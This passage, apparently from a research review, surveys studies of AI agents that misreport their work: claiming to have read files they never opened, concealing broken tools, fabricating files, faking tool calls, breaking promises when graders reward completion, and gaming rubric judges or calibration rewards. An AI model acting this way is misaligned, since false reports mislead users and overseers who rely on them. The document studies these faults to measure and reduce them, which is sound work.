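The percentages in the last three columns refer only to runs with an untouched file. Grok 4.6 makes false statements in 9.8% of these runs, the lowest rate of the twelve, and would rank as the most honest if a test counted only false statements. But it usually doesn't mention the untouched file, and when omissions also count, it misleads the user in 75.6% of these runs, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5.

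Some of the false claims are extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 files and reported that it had read all of them in full. A true report can also mislead by omission. GPT-5.6 Terra opened 136 of the 221 payments files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and a reader could easily think the agent had examined every module.

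Other runs show that models can report partial work well. In one, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line, said how many of those came from each folder, and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

The lenient measure probably misses some overclaims. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. In another run that touched every file, GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the text, and the benchmark classes that run as complete.

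The researchers had the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, assess each incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap. This agreement shows that the verdicts are repeatable, but not that they are correct.

The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. The researchers refined the reviews mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they made the collections large and scattered partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. The results are stronger evidence that the behaviour occurs in every model tested than of how often it occurs in ordinary tasks.

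### What the untouched files contained

To test whether the gaps mattered, the researchers planted 15 defects, one to four in each collection. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that didn't mention the gap missed 42.0%.

In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files but said that it had read the service's full source. It missed all four defects, including an interface that returned customers' full card numbers. It never opened three of the four files that contained the defects.

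Runs in which the agent admitted gaps in its work had the highest miss rate, 76.8%. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were also harder to find, so the comparison doesn't show that candid agents are worse reviewers. But it does show that an admission is useful to the user as a sign that someone still has to look for defects.

Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had reached them, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise. If an agent never had a chance to see a defect, overclaiming in its report didn't cause it to miss that defect. The false claim does harm afterwards, by removing the user's reason to check.

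### Delegation to subagents

An agent can divide a long review among subagents, which are additional copies of a model. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running six Claude and GPT models on all five reviews, telling them either to use subagents or to work alone. Each condition had 600 runs.

| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
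| Lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an untouched file | 342 | 195 |
| Of those, share that claimed full coverage | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Of those, share that misled by claim or omission | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. A user would still receive fewer misleading reports with subagents. Based on the percentages in the last row, about 276 of the 600 solo runs (46%) produced misleading reports, compared with about 183 of the 600 delegated runs (about 31%).

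The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% is also hard to interpret because the two groups of incomplete runs differ. Delegation helped complete many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete. Those that remained incomplete may have had smaller gaps that were easier to overlook, so the rate could have risen even if the agents were equally honest.

Delegation also weakens the assumption that the agent had the evidence when it wrote its report. The benchmark combines the files that the main agent and its subagents read, but the main agent may have received only a summary from each subagent. If a subagent skips four files and says that it covered its folder, the main agent can pass on the falsehood without having seen anything that contradicts it. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model's safety tests, in which Anthropic acknowledges that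 the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. The user is misled whether or not the main agent saw the evidence, but improving only the main agent's reporting wouldn't prevent falsehoods that originate with subagents.

### Reports from real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work. The developers had published the session records, which came from 1,639 software projects. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. After a second check, they had 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

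In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. For example, an agent might say that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent also violated an explicit instruction, sometimes while reporting that it had met the developer's condition.

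Tang and colleagues also report that misreporting makes up a growing share of episodes, while episodes as a whole have become less frequent. Misreporting accounts for 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in code editors, and command-line sessions became a larger part of the data over time. Within each type of session, the upward trend was not statistically significant, so the growing share doesn't mean that agents misreport more often than before.

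Counting only episodes in which a developer objected leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues therefore also randomly sampled sessions from one of the two datasets and chose one report from each. They compared 435 reports with the agents' records and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 two, and 57 three or more.

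To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues took misreporting episodes from Tang and colleagues and kept those in which the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. Of the 339 such claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported observations, 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations, and 8.3% attributed evidence to the wrong source or version. A claim could belong to more than one category.

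These percentages can't be combined or ranked, because they answer different questions:

| Figure | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22.58% misreported work | Episodes in which a developer objected to something | Tang and colleagues |
| 37.24% had a false or unsupported claim | Reports from randomly sampled sessions | Yang and colleagues |
| 69.3% overstated success | Claims that a user challenged and the agent admitted were wrong | Yang and colleagues |
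| 80.4% misled by claim or omission | Benchmark runs with an untouched file | Smyth and colleagues |

The share of all reports that overstate success can't be reliably estimated by multiplying 37.24% by 69.3%, which gives about a quarter, because overstated success is probably overrepresented among the challenged claims. Users easily notice when a feature that the agent called finished doesn't work, but they are less likely to notice that the agent credited a piece of text to the wrong component. The 37.24% figure includes reports with a single wrong technical explanation, which OverclaimBench does not count, but excludes reports that mislead only by omission. Because it comes from tasks that were not designed to elicit false reports, it is the better guide to everyday use, at least among developers who publish their sessions.

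Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In two cases, an agent drew too large a conclusion from something that had happened. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked. Another reported that a fix was running in production and healthy, but the healthy result came from an older version of the software.

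Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40.28% of users' messages about agents' false claims, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions, although the broken software may explain part of the difference. Users took a median of three turns to deal with a false claim.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a report, the agent's records and a checklist based on the kinds of error they had found. It identified 87% of the false or unsupported claims in the random sample, while the same model found 60% when given only a simple request to look for such claims. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms. These results suggest that automatic checking of reports is feasible, at least for claims that the agent states outright.

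### Broken tools and invented files

Misreporting is easier to study when researchers give agents tasks they cannot complete. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. They define it as an agent reporting more success than its record of actions shows, whatever the agent intended.

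They gave eleven models 200 tasks in five groups, each with a different obstacle. The table gives averages across the models.

| Obstacle | What the agents did without saying so | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answered as if nothing had failed | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the needed information | Answered as if it did | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Used the other file's content | 53.6% |
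| No download tool is available | Concealed the failed download | 72.0% |
| | Created a fake version of the file | 22.3% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Concealed the failed download | 60.7% |
| | Created a fake version of the file | 45.0% |

The logs show that the agents had often just seen the evidence of failure. In one medical task, the agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", but the agent then chose a specific dose and gave a plausible explanation for it. Other agents wrote entire medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file names, and analysed them as if they had downloaded them. The researchers counted an agent as honest if its answer or the file gave any hint that the content was artificial.

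The required answer format also affected the results. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to say that the file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rate of concealed failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Answering only "B" is still misleading if the agent guessed, but the user's instruction contributed to the omission.

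Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced the rates from 64–83% to 25–50%. So the models could report failures more often than they did by default, but a plain instruction didn't ensure that they would. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests used a simple agent framework with deliberately broken tools, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current products.

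### False claims, omissions and unreported actions

Overclaiming is the best-documented fault in agents' reports. All four studies found agents that said they had done something when the record or the developer's next message showed otherwise.

Omissions are harder to count because the researcher first has to decide what the report should have contained. OverclaimBench solves this by having the agent review a known set of files and describe the scope of its review. Yang and colleagues check the claims in a report one by one, so an agent passes if it says nothing about the files it skipped. They warn that a training reward only for avoiding false claims would favour leaving things out.

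There is much less evidence on agents taking actions that go beyond the request and not reporting them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents silently switched to another local file in more than half of the relevant tasks, and some created fake files. Both count as unrequested and unreported actions, but they happened when the agents could not do the task the way they were asked to.

Tang and colleagues classify 10.20% of their episodes as cases where the agent did more than the developer asked. In some, the agent took a question about the code as permission to change it. The category doesn't record whether the agent disclosed the extra work, so it would include an unwanted change that the agent announced but miss a silent one that escaped notice. In one of their eleven episodes of hard-to-reverse damage, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work.

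To measure this fault properly, a researcher would have to list every logged command that changed something, decide which changes the user would want to know about, and check whether the report mentions them. None of these studies does this for ordinary work, so we know much more about how often agents claim work they didn't do than about how often they leave out work that nobody requested.

### What developers report about their own models

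OpenAI's o3 was an early and prominent example of an agent claiming actions it never took. As evidence, Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation of a pre-release version by the research organisation Transluce. OpenAI attributed these false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it later trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came after that change but still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

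Anthropic's models seem to do much better on one of the company's own tests. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary account of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes a test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. It reports dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5. These figures are second-hand, so they are less reliable than the counts in OverclaimBench. *Claude Opus 4.8* by thezvi, a commentary on that model's system card, also describes a clear improvement in the model's honesty, especially in agentic work.

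Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary less than 5% of the time in Anthropic's test, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 73.6% of its incomplete reviews. Part of the gap arises because the second figure excludes the 47 of 100 runs in which Fable 5 touched every file. It made the false claim in 39% of all runs, which is still more than eight times the figure in Anthropic's test.

The tests also require the model to notice different things. When code fails a test, the log contains an error message that the model can repeat in its summary. No such message appears when the agent never opens a file, so to report the omission it has to compare the files it was supposed to read with those it did read. A model could therefore become very reliable at reporting bad news that is already in the log without getting better at noticing omissions.

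This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, Fable 5 should make far fewer false claims when a program gives it a list of the files it hasn't opened just before it writes its report. If the rate stayed high, the model would be making false claims despite evidence as plain as a failing test, and Anthropic's low figure would apply only to situations that closely resemble Anthropic's test.

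Other honesty measures in the cards also concern different behaviour. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 shows markedly less hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, yet Sonnet 5 misled the user in 82.7% of its incomplete reviews. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. The agents in OverclaimBench received no such prompts. Anthropic also reports there that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception, but a model could still overclaim frequently, since an agent needs no long-term plan to write that it has read a file.

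### Apparent success and rival explanations

Smyth and colleagues took their framing from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued in April 2026 that frontier agents oversell incomplete work. In their summary, the agents optimise for apparent success at the expense of actual success and honesty.

Training could produce overclaiming in two ways, according to Smyth and colleagues. Graders may have scored convincing reports above candid ones, an incentive that theory predicts when graders see only the message. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. The reward would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on tasks long or tedious enough for the model to skip. The second explanation doesn't require any grader to prefer a false report, so an overclaim does not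 necessarily mean that graders' preferences were biased.

Some evidence suggests that agents adapt to what a grader can see. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that agents cheated more on its hardest tasks. They also cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records tested ways to tamper with those records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent's log is therefore reliable evidence only if the agent can't alter it.

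None of this shows that training on apparent success caused the overclaims in OverclaimBench. The researchers tested finished models and say that the cause is beyond the scope of their study. The benchmark also can't show whether agents overstate their work more often than they understate it, as this explanation predicts. It counts any run that touched every file as complete, whatever the report says, so it would miss an agent that did all the work but reported doing less.

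A simpler explanation for some errors is that the agent has lost track of what it did. In a long session, early tool calls may drop out of the context or become hard to find among thousands of later lines. This may well explain some errors in long sessions and some that involve subagents, but if it were the main cause, overclaims should be rare in short tasks. It can't explain why Fable 5 claimed to have read all 100 files for the billing service after opening 41, because those files contain only about 17,000 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. Nor can it explain why the agents in Guo and colleagues' tests concealed failures that had just occurred.

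Poor self-monitoring is a stronger rival explanation. The agent may still have the information in its context but not check its report against it. The agent that pushed to the wrong branch could have discovered its mistake, and did so once the user questioned its report. Checking is also difficult for models. GPT-6 Astra missed two in five false claims when it had the records and a simple request to look for errors. However, one would expect more capable models to monitor themselves better and so write fewer misleading reports. Smyth and colleagues found no such effect of capability within either the Claude or the GPT family.

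Agents may also be imitating human summaries. People usually write review reports and release notes after finishing the work, and rarely list what they skipped. A model that has read many of these documents may write "reviewed all files" because they normally contain such a phrase. Smyth and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the proof review. When they gave a model only a defective proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and then approved the proof. In those runs it also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers' suggested interpretation is that the models recognised a familiar argument and did not check the one on the page.

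The logs of ordinary sessions can't establish why agents misreport their work. Tang and colleagues tried to assign a cause to each of their episodes, but in 48.17% of the cause labels for misreported work, they recorded that the log didn't reveal one.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. After an agent has read six of ten files, the researcher asks it to list the files it hasn't opened, then asks for the final report. If the agent can't list them, it has lost the information or can't retrieve it. If it lists the four files correctly and then reports them as unread, the original problem was probably a failure to check. If it lists them correctly but still claims a full review, neither lost information nor a failure to check explains the claim. Researchers could then run the same test on the model before and after reinforcement learning. Imitation should produce the false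 claim in both versions, while a learned preference for apparent success should make it more common in the later one.

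## Experiments that change what the grader rewards

A log can show that a model overclaimed without showing why. To get closer to the cause, researchers change the reward, or what the model believes about the reward, and keep the rest of the set-up as constant as they can. The graders in these experiments are mostly programs and AI judges. As far as is known, none of the experiments trained a model on people's own choices, so the results are better evidence about automated grading than about human feedback.

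### Opposite beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about the automated grader that scores code, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They used saved checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

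To change the model's beliefs, the researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and fine-tuned the model on them. They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so the model couldn't copy a described behaviour.

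Results from training on documents about the grader alone would be hard to interpret, because a model that learns what the grader rewards may infer that users and developers want it too. Each set of documents therefore described two authorities with opposite preferences. In the honesty experiment, one copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool in a coding task they would fail without it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

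| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then wrote that the grader runs unit tests and described its own plan as "explicit deception". It made the promise and used the tool anyway. It also did not tell the user that it had used the tool.

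This experiment tests whether a model behaves the same when its audience changes, and the late checkpoint fails. It kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but 13% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Testing it only under the first belief would have suggested that it was honest.

A task about falsifying logs gave a similar result. The model faced bad consequences unless it put false figures in a regulatory report. Its beliefs about the grader had little effect on how often the early checkpoint falsified the figures, but a large effect on how often the late checkpoint did.

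The researchers also tested whether later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority they read about. They used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set up conflicting preferences between every pair drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Over four checkpoints, sensitivity to the grader's preferences increased on average, while results for pairs without the grader changed little. The increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others.

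Before using the method on o3, the researchers tried it on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers then compared ordinary models with versions that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shifts were 2 and 15 points.

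The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they made it less honest. It already behaved as if the grader rewarded completion, and only the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty changed this. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they drew attention to promises in general.

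These results are good evidence that o3's honesty on such tasks depended more on the grader as reinforcement learning went on. However, they come from one training run and versions OpenAI never released, and they don't show how a model would respond to beliefs about human raters.

### When a bluff pays

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) changed the reward. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which tests can refute but never prove. The model receives a reward of *b* for "correct", without any check, and *r* for "buggy" with a working counterexample. It therefore receives *b* even when it bluffs by calling a buggy function "correct".

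Suppose a fraction *p* of the model's counterexamples work. An honest attempt then earns *pr* on average, against *b* for the bluff, so honesty should survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For one of the code models, *p* was 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a working counterexample and 0.8 for "correct", the ratio is about 0.92 and bluffing earns more on average. Raising the reward for a counterexample to 1.2 lifts the ratio to 1.10, and honesty earns more. The training algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so even a small difference in average reward pushes the model toward the behavior that earns more.

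Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven conditions. Four used logic puzzles, two used code, and one used school maths problems on which the model could say "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Most runs with a ratio below 1 did, but some recovered.

To explain the recoveries, the paper compares the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both give the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's reward rises as the model improves. On one puzzle task with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered and ended 68–85% honest, while every lottery run collapsed into bluffing. Under the checker, the share of valid attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1. The model has to get good at the honest work before bluffs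 crowd out its attempts, which is the race the paper's title refers to.

In the earlier example of the agent that writes "done" after every task, the agent gained more from hiding failures when it succeeded more often. Here the reward for a bluff is fixed, so greater skill only strengthens the incentive to be honest. Which case applies to a real agent depends on whether its grader adjusts its trust based on the agent's record.

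On at least one of the puzzle tasks, the collapsed models still held the information they misreported. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the same probe still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly 92–99% of the time. These models resemble Frankfurt's liar more than his bullshitter, although a probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects.

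### Paying too much for bad news

If a low reward for finding bugs teaches bluffing, a developer could raise the reward, but only up to a limit. Updates that make a model more likely to call faulty programs buggy also make it more likely to call correct programs buggy. Training on correct programs counteracts this, but not enough above a certain ratio. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how strongly updates on one kind of program affect verdicts on the other, and used this to predict a ceiling at a ratio of about 2.15–2.2 for both code models. They then trained each model once below the ceiling and once above it. The table shows how often the models called correct programs correct.

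| Model | Before training | Ratio 2, step 100 | Ratio 3, by step 40 | Ratio 3, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 80% | 79% | 13% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 30% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models recognised 93% and 87% of buggy programs but also rejected about half of all sound ones. A developer who measured only how often the models admitted bad news would have thought the training had succeeded. The two ratios fall on either side of the predicted ceiling but don't show exactly where it is, and each result comes from a single run.

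The useful range on code is narrow. At 1.25, just above the bluffing threshold, both models at first almost entirely stopped reporting bugs, and they were still recovering when training ended. The researchers estimate that honesty rises from the start only above about 2.1, almost at the ceiling.

One proposal is to start with a large reward for honest verdicts and cut it once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the cut in all three runs. Models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to 4–15% honest, then recovered to 20–47% by the end.

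A simpler solution worked on the puzzles, where a program can check evidence for either verdict. When the models were rewarded only for verdicts with valid evidence, they stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout. Something similar should be possible for the agent that read six of ten files, because its log records which files it opened. Developers wouldn't have to reward an unchecked claim of full coverage or choose a reward value for admitting a gap.

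The models were small and gave one-word verdicts under a deliberately flawed reward, so the thresholds will differ for an agent that writes a paragraph about its work. The ceiling still matters for any scheme that rewards admissions of failure, because an agent could learn to report failure on tasks it had finished.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

AI judges can also reward bluffs. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer science questions, using an AI judge, Qwen3-32B, to score each answer against a rubric. Before this training, one model learned to imitate complete answers by a larger teacher model that had seen the rubric. The other wrote its own answers, and the same teacher, still with the rubric, guided it word by word.

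The model that had imitated complete answers learned to state that its work met the requirements. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, it wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The derivation was missing, but the judge gave it full marks. The other model supplied formulas and scored 0.648.

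Wang and colleagues searched for such claims by keyword and had the same judge regrade the answers they found. This time they told the judge to give no credit for a claim alone and to quote the text that met each criterion.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Answers flagged at step 600 | Original average score | Average after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
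| Guidance on its own answers | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Under stricter instructions, the judge withdrew more than half of the imitating model's score. The judge could therefore detect the missing content, but its original prompt had not required this check. A program that checked the judge's quotations lowered the score only a little further, from 0.422 to 0.404.

The researchers regraded existing answers with a stricter judge but didn't train a model against it. Such training might have led to subtler bluffs. Another of their runs suggests that models can find more than one way to exploit a judge. For this run, the researchers replaced the original teacher's instructions to maximise its score with a request for a complete answer. The model this teacher prepared then learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, the model told the reader to discuss performance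 and provide a numerical example, did neither itself, and received 30 points out of 30. Late in training, a rule for spotting such outlines flagged 42.6% of the model's answers, though the rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice. Regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Training used the same judge and rubrics after both methods of preparation, but widespread bluffing followed only one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's complete answers already contained some claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. This fits the formula for the trained model, in which a phrase's frequency depends on both its reward and how often the starting model used it. By step 600, all eight sampled answers received full marks on 41.2% of the imitating model's prompts. On those prompts, the rubric score did not reward a real answer more than a claim of one.

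### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer who knows the right answers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In the method of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to penalise confidence that turns out to be misplaced. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right:

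| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 100% | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.20 |
| Best answer | 60% | 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × (−0.36) = 0.36 |
| Deliberately wrong answer | 0% | 0 |

Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring would give the best answer an average reward of 0.60, whatever confidence the model stated. With the Brier term, the model earns the most by stating its confidence accurately. If the chance of being right is *p*, the highest average reward is *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

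Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short passages, some of which lacked the relevant information. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, its calibration error was 0.37 and its accuracy was 63.0%. With the new reward, the error was only 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, ordinary training raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21 without reducing accuracy. The better calibration therefore extended beyond the kind of question used in training, although an error of 0.21 is still large.

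In one variant, the researchers gave a model some worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on maths. It became the best calibrated of their maths models, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped considerably.

The weight of the penalty matters a great deal. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) doubled the Brier term. A model with a 40% chance of being right then earns more by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence (0) than by making an honest attempt (−0.08 on average). The table shows how the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model changed on questions about passages.

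| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with the Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with the Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as expected from the incentive. Under rewards that allowed this trick, some answers late in training were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost nothing on one collection of maths problems but hardly affected it on another, so a bad incentive doesn't always produce the behaviour it rewards.

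Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence breaks Grice's maxim of Quantity when the model could have offered a useful guess, even though the answer seems modest and is perfectly calibrated if the grader counts "Unknown" as wrong. The original weighting discourages such answers, both in theory and in these experiments.

Neither study tested the wording of ordinary prose. A model could give an accurate 60% confidence in an answer and still write an explanation that sounds certain. Unlike the earlier repairs to reward models, this reward also requires knowing the right answer. For an agent's report, that means checking its claims against the log.

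### Rewards for admitting failure

OpenAI took a more direct approach with GPT-5, rewarding it for admitting when it couldn't complete a task. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes three kinds of partly or wholly impossible tasks. Some were coding tasks that lacked network access or hardware, or were too large to finish. In the second kind, OpenAI disabled a tool or made it return errors. In the third, it removed something essential from the request, such as the image the user was asking about.

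The table compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model held back (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The largest improvements came on tests that closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, a benchmark by other researchers that covers a wider range of flawed questions, the gain was 9 percentage points. We would expect this pattern if the model had mainly learned to recognise certain kinds of obstacle. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of any improvement came from the new reward.

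Independent tests also suggest that the training carried over unevenly. Guo and colleagues found GPT-5 much safer than other models when it couldn't download a file, which they attribute to OpenAI's training against deception. But when the tool for reading a file was broken, a situation OpenAI had included in training, GPT-5 hid the problem in 62.5% of tasks, the same as the average for the eleven models tested. When the file lacked the needed information, the rate was 75%, against an average of 76.4%. The fixed answer format in many of these tasks may explain some of the unreported problems.

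Measured rates of deception also depend heavily on how deception is defined. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that a stricter definition reduced the rate of covert actions on one impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. The gap between 47% and 17% in the coding test is informative because OpenAI applied the same measure to both models, but neither figure can be compared directly with rates from other tests.

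Later OpenAI models have shown new forms of the problem. For its GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, OpenAI reran the deception tests and added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. An unnecessary confirmation looks like a grounding act, the kind of question a careful colleague would ask. OpenAI doesn't link either behaviour to the reward for admitting failure, but both show that a model can learn habits that only look conscientious. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this training began, still usually failed to mention files they hadn't read. That task was feasible, so learning to admit that a task is impossible would not necessarily have taught a model to notice its own omissions.

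After GPT-4o's problems with flattery, OpenAI also changed the reward, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score to train GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5. In early tests with real users, flattering responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The drop in real use makes it unlikely that the model had only learned to pass OpenAI's test, although the company probably judged flattery in much the same way in both cases.

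In December 2025, OpenAI proposed another approach, in which the model writes a "confession" about its conduct and receives a separate reward for it, so confessing doesn't lower its reward for the task. Suppose a false "done" earns 1, admitting failure in the final report earns 0, and an accurate confession adds 0.5 in either case. After a failure, the model earns the most, 1.5, by telling the user "done" and then confessing. The developer learns the truth, but the model has as much incentive as before to mislead the user, and a user who never reads the confession is no better informed.

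Confessions can therefore help people monitor a model even if training on them doesn't teach it to write accurate reports. The grader also needs evidence of what happened, or it will reward confessions that only sound frank. Researchers would have to test whether models trained this way also write more accurate final reports.

### Ratings after the outcome

The remedy closest to ordinary human feedback is to ask for the rating after the outcome is known, as in the *RLHS* shopping experiments described earlier. A customer who rates immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and an assistant that exaggerates makes that prediction more favorable, which raises its rating. When a simulation supplies the outcome without using what the assistant said, exaggeration no longer makes the outcome look better. This holds even if the simulation contains errors, as long as the assistant's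 words don't influence them.

An AI model provided all the ratings in training, but 200 people tested the trained assistants. They shopped with an assistant trained on either immediate or delayed ratings and rated it from 1 to 5, both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers also scored each decision −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, depending on its price.

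| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

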